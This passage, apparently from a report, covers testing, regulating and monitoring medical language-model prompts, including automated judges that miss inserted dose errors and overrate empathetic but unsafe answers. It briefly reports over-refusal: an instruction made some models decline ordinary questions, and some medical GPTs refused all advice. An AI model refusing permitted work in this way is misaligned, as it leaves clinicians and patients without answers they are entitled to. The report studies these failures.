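The prompts in experiments 3 and 8 both told the model to add nothing that wasn't in the transcript, so this restriction can't explain the difference in their results. Experiment 8 dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death". It added instructions to keep quantities, to record important negative findings such as the absence of fever, and to mark a problem's status as unknown if the transcript didn't give it. Most of these additions were about completeness, and omissions fell sharply.

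Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but the template, the style rules and the opening all changed between these two experiments, so the improvement can't be credited to any single line of the prompt. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could also be due to chance. If five errors fell at random across the two sets, a split at least that uneven would happen more than a third of the time. The drop from 61 major omissions to none is much harder to explain by chance.

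One prompt asked the model to break the transcript into short facts, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, before another step wrote the note. This made the notes worse, with minor hallucinations rising from five to 29, and the researchers abandoned the change before grading its safety. The result fits other evidence that extra reasoning steps can worsen a model's performance on clinical text.

Two other comparisons had mixed results. Experiment 8 had fewer omissions than the original prompt from experiment 1 but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor. Experiment 16, a later template-based method, had more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than experiment 8. A team tracking only one kind of error might have made the wrong choice in either case.

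Testing the prompts on the same consultations made the comparisons fair, but the winning prompts had no final test on unseen consultations. When many prompts are compared on 25 consultations, the best one will rank first partly by luck. One experiment used a second public collection, but the article doesn't discuss its results.

The claim that the best prompts beat human note-takers also needs qualification. An earlier study found that notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions each. Notes in Experiment 8 averaged 3.4 omissions (84 in 25 notes), only slightly fewer. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes, which contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

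### Grading the harm

Asgari and colleagues graded major errors with a method borrowed from medical device safety, which combines the likelihood of an error with its worst consequence. Their 2024 preprint, *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*, gives the scores, from 1 for the lowest risk to 5 for the highest:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
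|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 90%) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (60–90%) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (10–60%) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (1–10%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (under 1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Here "major" means the death or permanent disability of one patient, and "catastrophic" means the same for several patients. An invented instruction that could kill a patient scores 3 if it appears in one note out of 25, the same as a trivial inconvenience that appears in nearly every note. Most hospitals would want to fix the first problem long before the second, so the score is better for sorting errors than for deciding which ones are acceptable.

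Twenty-five notes are also too few to estimate the likelihood column reliably. If none of them contains a particular error, the rule of three puts the upper bound on that error's rate at about 12%, which falls in the "medium" row. A team would need about 300 notes without that error to justify "very low".

### Who should mark the answers

The cheapest way to mark answers is to have software compare them with fixed answers. It can check whether a reply gives 1,200 mg as the daily limit, or whether the model declined a question it should have declined. The same reply always gets the same mark, which makes the method useful for repeated runs. But it can't give credit for a sensible answer that nobody anticipated, and it misses an invented warning that follows a correct answer.

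Clinicians can notice both, but they are slow and often disagree, and their agreement in the persona study was only moderate. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, whether deliberately inserted errors could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Paired reviewers agreed on 81 of 117 cases (69%). Agreement rose to 84% after the researchers excluded four types of error whose effects this question captures poorly, including unnecessary urgency and overconfidence. A hospital therefore needs two reviewers per answer, a written definition of harm, and someone to settle disagreements.

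A second language model can grade thousands of answers overnight. Many evaluations now give this automated judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Doctors often write the rubric for each question. For a question about isotretinoin, one criterion might be that the answer warns against use in pregnancy. The judge checks the answer against each criterion and adds up the points.

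Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubrics detect medical errors. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three medical benchmarks, then had another model insert one error into each copy of an answer while leaving the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and fabricated evidence. A judge then scored the original and the altered answer against the same rubric.

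The most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues summarised the results in a score called the paired AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \text{share of pairs the original wins} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share of ties}$$

A judge that always preferred the original answer would score 1, and one that guessed would score 0.5. The judge scored 0.599 on HealthBench, so the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered answer. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test for clinicians, the judge did little better than chance.

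The rubrics missed errors mainly because no criterion covered the fact that changed. In the sample, HealthBench averages 11.45 criteria per question and HealthBench Professional averages 2.16. Dose errors were among the least often detected, although the clinicians strongly agreed that such errors could change treatment. A doctor writing a rubric can require a warning about pregnancy, but can't list every wrong dose that a model might add.

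The errors were inserted, and the originals may have already contained mistakes, so the study doesn't show how often rubrics miss natural errors. It still gives hospitals good reason not to treat an unchanged rubric score as proof that a new prompt introduced no errors.

Checking each claim against web sources caught many of the missed errors. It flagged the inserted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, but a hospital using the method would have to send more than half of its apparently good answers to a clinician.

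### Judges that reward a kind tone

Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), who work for John Snow Labs, which sells AI software for health care, found another weakness in automated judges in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*. Three clinicians wrote 1,500 scenarios on subjects such as medical errors, privacy and bias, many with deliberate complications such as missing information or conflicting details. The researchers tested 11 models on 690 of them, chosen at random.

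GPT-5 gave the first scores, and people reviewed 760 of the roughly 7,600 responses, including all the high-risk ones. Most of their corrections concerned dangerous situations such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 tended to overrate empathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step. A prompt that asks for warmth could therefore raise an automated score without making the advice safer.

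GPT-5 was also tested, and came second with an average of 0.979 out of 1. That result may be fair, but a judge from a different company would have avoided the question of bias. Some other scores are odd. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.791, well below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.887, which could mean there was a problem with the settings or the scoring.

The lowest scores are more useful to a hospital than the averages because, as Feier and colleagues argue, worst cases matter more for patient safety. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-5 never fell below 0.53. A single zero can also come from a technical fault or a marking error, so a person should read the response before anyone draws conclusions about the model.

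Before relying on its own judge, a team could take 100 answers that a pharmacist has approved, change the dose or remove an essential warning in half of them, and count how many altered answers the judge catches and how many good ones it rejects. If the judge misses many of the altered answers, clinicians should mark the answers to high-risk questions themselves. The judge should mark answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

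### What public tests leave out

Public benchmarks save a team the work of writing questions, but the older ones no longer separate the best models well. *InclusionMed* started from 388 candidate benchmarks and independently reran eight. It dropped three tests of medical knowledge because models already scored too close to the maximum. It also dropped HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations that OpenAI had released only in May 2025, because it distinguished too poorly between models.

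*InclusionMed* kept HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks drawn from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a model, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a competing medical system. The ten strongest models in *InclusionMed*'s overall ranking all scored higher on its patient communication tasks than on its clinical decision tasks. *InclusionMed* also uses 312 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and counts an answer as successful only if the diagnosis is right and the model makes no unsupported diagnostic claims. This rule is closer to what a hospital cares about than a score that deducts only a few points for a fabrication.

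The five benchmarks that *InclusionMed* uses primarily test the work of health professionals and administrators, rather than focusing on patients or the public. A developer of a chatbot for patients therefore can't infer much from a model's place in the *InclusionMed* ranking.

Results on HealthBench Professional also show how much a model's score depends on the product built around it. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a ranking of published scores, lists GPT-5.4 at 48.1 points on its own and 59 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who created the benchmark, gave physicians unlimited time and web access, and the physicians scored 43.7. The 11-point difference between the two GPT-5.4 scores could come from the system prompt, searches or other software. A hospital that rents the plain model and writes its own prompt can't assume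 it will get either score.

The same ranking lists four versions of the MDIA system, whose scores rose from 52.2 to 62.7. The later versions may well be better, but repeated attempts on one public set of questions can also fit a system to that set. A hospital can avoid the same mistake by testing its prompts on a locked set of questions.

*MDIA* warns of a possible conflict of interest when the company that issues a benchmark also sells models, as OpenAI does. Scores from different companies may not be comparable. LLM Reference, another ranking site, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 in July 2026 but cautions against comparing that figure with Anthropic's, because the companies score the benchmark differently.

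Benchmarks built specifically for hallucinations don't test models under deployed prompts either. Seo and colleagues' *DAHL* has 8,573 questions drawn from biomedical papers. It splits each answer into single claims, checks them with a model that searches the web, and reports the share that are true. This is more precise than marking a whole answer right or wrong. But the researchers gave the models only the questions, and most of the models had no training in following instructions. They also excluded replies such as "I don't know", so the score can't show whether an instruction to decline prevents errors or causes over-refusal.

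Feier and colleagues also gave the models no additional context, and each scenario was a single exchange. HealthBench Professional is closer to real use, but only 22% of its cases contain a second message from the user, according to *MDIA*. The standard test doesn't include a hospital's leaflets, records or rules.

A team can still use public questions in its own paired test by running each question with the assistant's documents, once with the system prompt and once without it. It would have to leave out questions beyond the assistant's scope or count a refusal as the right response to them. Since the public questions may already be in the model's training text, the locked questions from the team's own users should carry more weight in the release decision.

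## Approval, change control and monitoring

A good result on locked test questions shows how well a prompt works with one version of one model. Before anyone relies on the product, its developer also has to know whether it is legally a medical device and how to keep it safe when the prompt or model changes.

### When a language model is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Status depends on the intended use, so the same model can be part of a device in one product and not in another. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. In slides from March, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff list four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

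1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as discharge summaries, guidelines and approved drug labels.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The medicines assistant might qualify if only ward pharmacists use it. Its leaflets count as medical information, and the pharmacist can review each claim against the passage it cites. For the fourth condition, FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the software and what data it relies on. Gadiock and Ravitz, in *FDA loosens the reins*, advise companies that use language models to consider whether the training data are accessible enough for such a review. An evidence restriction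 makes the review easier, but less so if the model fills gaps with what it learned in training.

A version for patients can't use this exemption, which covers only software for professionals. FDA's device rules would still apply only if it met the definition of a device, and a tool that only displays a leaflet may not meet it. FDA's guidance page, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies cover patient and caregiver software that meets the definition.

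The slides include these examples:

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Recommends a specific approved antibiotic for a clinician to consider | No enforcement if it is the only appropriate option and the other conditions hold |
| Drafts a report summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | The same |
| Does this with information that nobody can trace to accepted sources | Device |
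| Detects possible sepsis or stroke and alerts a clinician | Device |
| Calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose for the patient | Device |

The third row gives some legal support for an evidence restriction, since a diagnosis drawn from a model's weights is hard to trace to any source. MedROAD V3's intensive-care alerts closely resemble what the fourth row describes.

It is less clear how the guidance applies to other products. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence. The law firm Covington adds in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) that the radiology example leaves most clinical documentation tools unaddressed.

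### Scope limits and disclaimers

A disclaimer such as "This is not medical advice" does little to change a product's regulatory status. OpenAI's marketing says that ChatGPT Health is not a diagnostic or symptom-screening tool, but an essay from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center argues that a manufacturer's claims about intended use aren't enough to escape FDA regulation.

A scope limit can matter more if it changes what the product is for. The Cures Act separately exempts administrative support for health facilities, which could cover an assistant that only books appointments, but the product's advertising and behaviour would have to match that use. If a company knew its booking assistant regularly gave advice on antibiotics, it would struggle to argue that the product was administrative just because the prompt forbade such advice.

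On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA proposes to judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. The proposed tests would penalise over-refusal as well as answers outside the permitted scope. They would also count sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm, which is a risk when a prompt gives the model the role of an emergency physician.

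The proposal in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. FDA's page for the paper describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency is taking comments until 19 October 2026. Even if FDA adopted all of it, developers would still not know which functions are devices, which is the first question they face. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA's paper doesn't settle this.

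### Which rules are binding

| US text | Force | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as amended by the Cures Act | Binding | Which software is a device |
| Quality Management System Regulation | Binding on device manufacturers | How they design, test and change devices |
| 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) | Binding | Which changes need a new clearance |
| Decision-support guidance, January 2026 | Guidance | How FDA interprets the exemption |
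| Change-control guidance, August 2025 | Guidance | Changes that FDA agrees to in advance |
| Discussion paper, August 2026 | Neither | Ideas for regulating generative AI |

FDA's guidance documents do not create legally enforceable duties, according to agency language quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. Manufacturers usually follow them because they show how FDA is likely to apply the binding rules. None of the binding texts in the table was written with system prompts in mind, so they apply to a prompt only when it is part of a device.

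The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is binding and also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose for the product, including any purpose stated in advertising. It has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes the steps for providers of medical language models: define the intended use, then estimate, reduce and monitor the risks. A prompt can be one way to reduce risk, but it can't replace defining the intended use. The EU's AI Act will add duties for many of these devices.

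The United Kingdom's device rules also depend on intended purpose. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which turn recorded consultations into notes, treats tools that summarise with generative AI as likely devices, a clearer answer than US developers have. Two NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, cover health software even if it isn't a device. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. A hospital in England that edits a prompt therefore has a clinical safety officer to consult, whether or not the product is a device.

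### What FDA has cleared so far

There are few precedents for FDA authorisation of medical language models. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found that none of the roughly 1,450 AI devices FDA has authorised used generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But according to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc had announced in June that FDA had cleared what UpDoc calls the first medical software with a patient-facing language model.

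The disagreement may come from how little the model is allowed to do. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* reports that, according to FDA's summary, the conversational part of UpDoc records blood glucose, meals and symptoms, while a physician defines every insulin-dosing instruction. Because the model never chooses a dose, this limit is much firmer than a sentence in a prompt and probably easier to defend to a regulator.

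### Editing one sentence

Suppose FDA has cleared the medicines assistant as a device. Pharmacists complain that it declines to answer too often, so a developer changes "Use only the product leaflets and the patient record" to "Use the product leaflets and the patient record where possible."

This changes the device's design. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the quality regulation requires new verification when a design changes after release. The regulation builds on ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to review and approve changes before they take effect. The regulation leaves each company to decide who signs and how many questions to test.

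The manufacturer must then decide whether the edit needs a new clearance. Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The binding rule, which Hendrix and Daley (2017) discuss, requires a new 510(k) for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and for major changes of intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives advice on applying the rule to software. Reporting on the draft guidance, the regulatory affairs society RAPS listed three signs that a new submission is likely: the change could create or alter a hazardous situation, it calls for a new risk control, or it affects how the device functions clinically.

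The edited sentence was meant to prevent unsupported doses. Weakening it could alter a hazard, so the manufacturer would struggle to argue that a new 510(k) is unnecessary. Correcting a spelling mistake in the same sentence would almost certainly not require one. This reading relies on analogy, because the guidance predates today's chatbots.

A manufacturer that expects to revise its prompt can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and how the company will assess them. Once FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan for the medicines assistant might allow rewording of the instruction to decline if the new version gives no dangerous dose on the locked questions and refuses no more of the ordinary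 questions than the old one. Adding children's doses would probably fall outside such a plan, because it extends the product to new patients.

If the assistant isn't a device, FDA's rules on changes don't apply and the hospital needs its own. It might divide the work like this:

| Change | Tests to repeat | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed message that never reaches the model | Whether it displays correctly | Developer |
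| Any sentence in the system prompt | All locked questions with the old and new wording, and the long conversations | Developer and lead pharmacist |
| A new model version | The same, plus the versions with one part of the prompt removed | Developer, lead pharmacist and clinical safety lead |
| A new group of users or type of question | New questions for that group, then a silent trial | The same three, after advice on device status |

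The team should repeat every question even when only one sentence of the prompt changes, because instructions often affect answers they weren't aimed at. For example, the reminder about off-topic questions made some models decline ordinary ones. The team should also replace some of the locked questions regularly, because they become a less reliable test with repeated use.

### When the supplier changes the model

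A model update can change the answers even when the prompt stays the same. Two versions of one supplier's model will usually respond more alike than Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 did to the same strict prompt, but nobody can assume they will.

Covington reports that, in the discussion paper, FDA makes the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device and asks what contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to supplier updates. FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a developer could describe its model to the agency and might commit to giving notice of updates. Suppliers have limited incentive to disclose this much, so a hospital shouldn't count on it.

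Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, advises them to negotiate fixed model versions and notice of changes. It has also proposed rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced updates. A hospital could do this cheaply by asking the model the same 50 questions each night, counting the answers that differ from the previous night's, and comparing that count with the usual variation between runs. A sudden jump in the count would justify an investigation but would not prove that the answers had become worse.

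Staying on one model version only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually retire old models. The team then has to repeat its tests by a deadline it didn't choose. Lenz points out that a device's performance may also drift without any discrete modification, which fits poorly with a regulation that requires new tests when the design changes.

### Silent trials and staged release

Many AI devices reach the US market based on tests with old records or fixed benchmarks. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA considers such tests a baseline, not designed to predict behaviour in live use. The discussion paper lists five ways to check a device clinically, from least to most rigorous: real inputs from past patients, a silent trial, trained actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study.

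In a silent trial, which FDA calls shadow deployment, the product runs in a live setting but the people giving care don't see its output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes it as one option for clinical confirmation, with the amount of evidence depending on the device's use and risk.

The hospital could send the medicines assistant a copy of each question that a ward sends to the pharmacy. A pharmacist would answer as usual without seeing the assistant's reply, and a second pharmacist would later compare the two answers. From this trial, the hospital would learn how often real questions involve misspelt names, missing leaflets or treatments that don't exist. The team could only guess these frequencies when it wrote its test set. If 600 independent answers contained no dangerous dose, the 95% upper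 confidence bound on the rate of dangerous doses would be about 0.5%, by the rule of three.

A silent trial can't show how people would use the answers, because they never see them. A tired nurse might follow a wrong dose that a pharmacist would question, and users might ask follow-up questions that the trial never tests. Staged release addresses this by starting with users who can catch mistakes, perhaps ten pharmacists who check every dose against the leaflet. The hospital can then add other pharmacists, followed by nurses, and should add patients last. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that FDA considers patient-facing functions potentially riskier because patients may not recognise a wrong answer.

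### Monitoring, error reports and withdrawal

The discussion paper lists prompts and models among the parts of a device that can change after release. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real answers, and watching for a gradual decline in performance.

Small samples need to be assessed over several weeks. If 2% of answers contain a serious error and a pharmacist reviews 50 random answers a week, more than a third of weekly samples will contain no serious errors. Over four weeks, the chance of seeing none falls to about 2%. The pharmacist should also read answers that are likely to be risky, such as answers to questions that name a drug no leaflet covers, but exclude them from the error rate estimate.

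Users need an easy way to report a bad answer. Each report should store the question, the reply, the retrieved passages and the versions of the prompt and model, because the team may be unable to reproduce the error without them. For medical devices, US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals have their own reporting duties.

The hospital should decide before release what would make it withdraw the assistant. It could switch off dosing answers the same day if even one dangerous dose reaches a patient. It could return the product to a silent trial if the error rate is well above the one in testing, or if the model changes without notice. Restoring the previous prompt is often the quickest response. RAPS reports that, under the draft guidance, returning a device to its last cleared specifications would most likely not need a new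 510(k), but this is possible only if the old model is still available.

A team can withdraw the model from just part of a product. The developers of the Taiwanese nursing handover tool, for example, stopped using the model only for vital signs. The medicines assistant could likewise show the leaflet's dosing section word for word while the team investigates a wrong dose.

FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release tests only one version of the model on one population, and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. The consultancy has a commercial interest in cheaper approvals, but its point about versions is sound. Lenz notes that FDA's device centre has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Some reluctance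 seems justified for medical chatbots, because monitoring finds an error only after someone has received it. The trade makes more sense for a tool whose users check each answer than for one that tells patients at home what dose to take.

### Medical chatbots in the GPT Store

Thousands of medical chatbots have already reached the public with far less scrutiny. OpenAI lets subscribers customize ChatGPT with written instructions, files and tools, and publish the resulting versions, called GPTs, in its GPT Store. Many are in effect domain-constrained prompts.

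*Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) searched the store with 171 medical keywords in January 2026 and found 6,233 medical GPTs after removing irrelevant results. One GPT developer had published 690 of them, and it is hard to believe that anyone tested each one carefully. About 91% of the 6,233 had no user ratings.

The researchers tested 1,500 of the GPTs, because testing all of them would have taken over a year under OpenAI's usage limits. Ranking the GPTs by number of conversations, they chose the top 1,000, a random 250 from the middle, and the bottom 250. They gave each GPT a clinical scenario from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and asked the same question five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the replies from 0 to 1.

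The average score was 0.92, and 25.13% of the GPTs scored 0.8 or lower. The score averages five criteria: factual accuracy, consistency with the prompt, completeness, reliable citations and justified inferences. The abstract describes 25–30% as having "low factual accuracy", but this isn't the share that gave wrong answers. A reply with the right diagnosis, zero for citations and perfect marks on the other four criteria would score exactly 0.8 and join the low group. So would a reply with a false statement and full marks for everything else.

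All five GPTs that scored zero had refused to give medical advice. Refusing may be excessive in a product that advertises diagnosis but correct in a wellness assistant. In both cases, a refusal scores lower than a confident wrong diagnosis.

Human reviewers checked the results for 300 of the GPTs and agreed with the automated scoring in 90.5% to 94.0% of cases. This is evidence that the automated scoring followed the rubric, but the rubric does not count factual errors.

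Popularity was a poor guide to quality. Scores of 0.8 or lower were about as common among the most popular GPTs (25%) as among the middle group (22%) and the least popular (30%). (The abstract puts the middle group among those at highest risk, although it did best on this measure.) Among the top 1,000, the score had almost no correlation with the number of conversations (−0.03) or with positive and negative reviews. Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that users rarely recognise clinical errors. That may be true, but one exam scenario is weak evidence about the answers those users received, and most GPTs scored too close together for a correlation to show much. The result is still a good reason for hospitals not to substitute star ratings for clinicians' review.

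The sample also can't give an error rate for the whole store, because the 1,000 most popular GPTs make up two-thirds of the sample but only 16% of the medical GPTs the researchers found. The study didn't record how much testing each creator had done, so it can't show that more testing would have raised the scores.

The researchers compared the GPTs with ten open medical models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, which averaged 0.46. The GPTs run on OpenAI's much stronger models, so that gap is weak evidence about the effect of the GPT creators' instructions. Asking plain ChatGPT the same question would have been far more informative, because it would have shown whether a medical GPT is more accurate than the chatbot it is built on.
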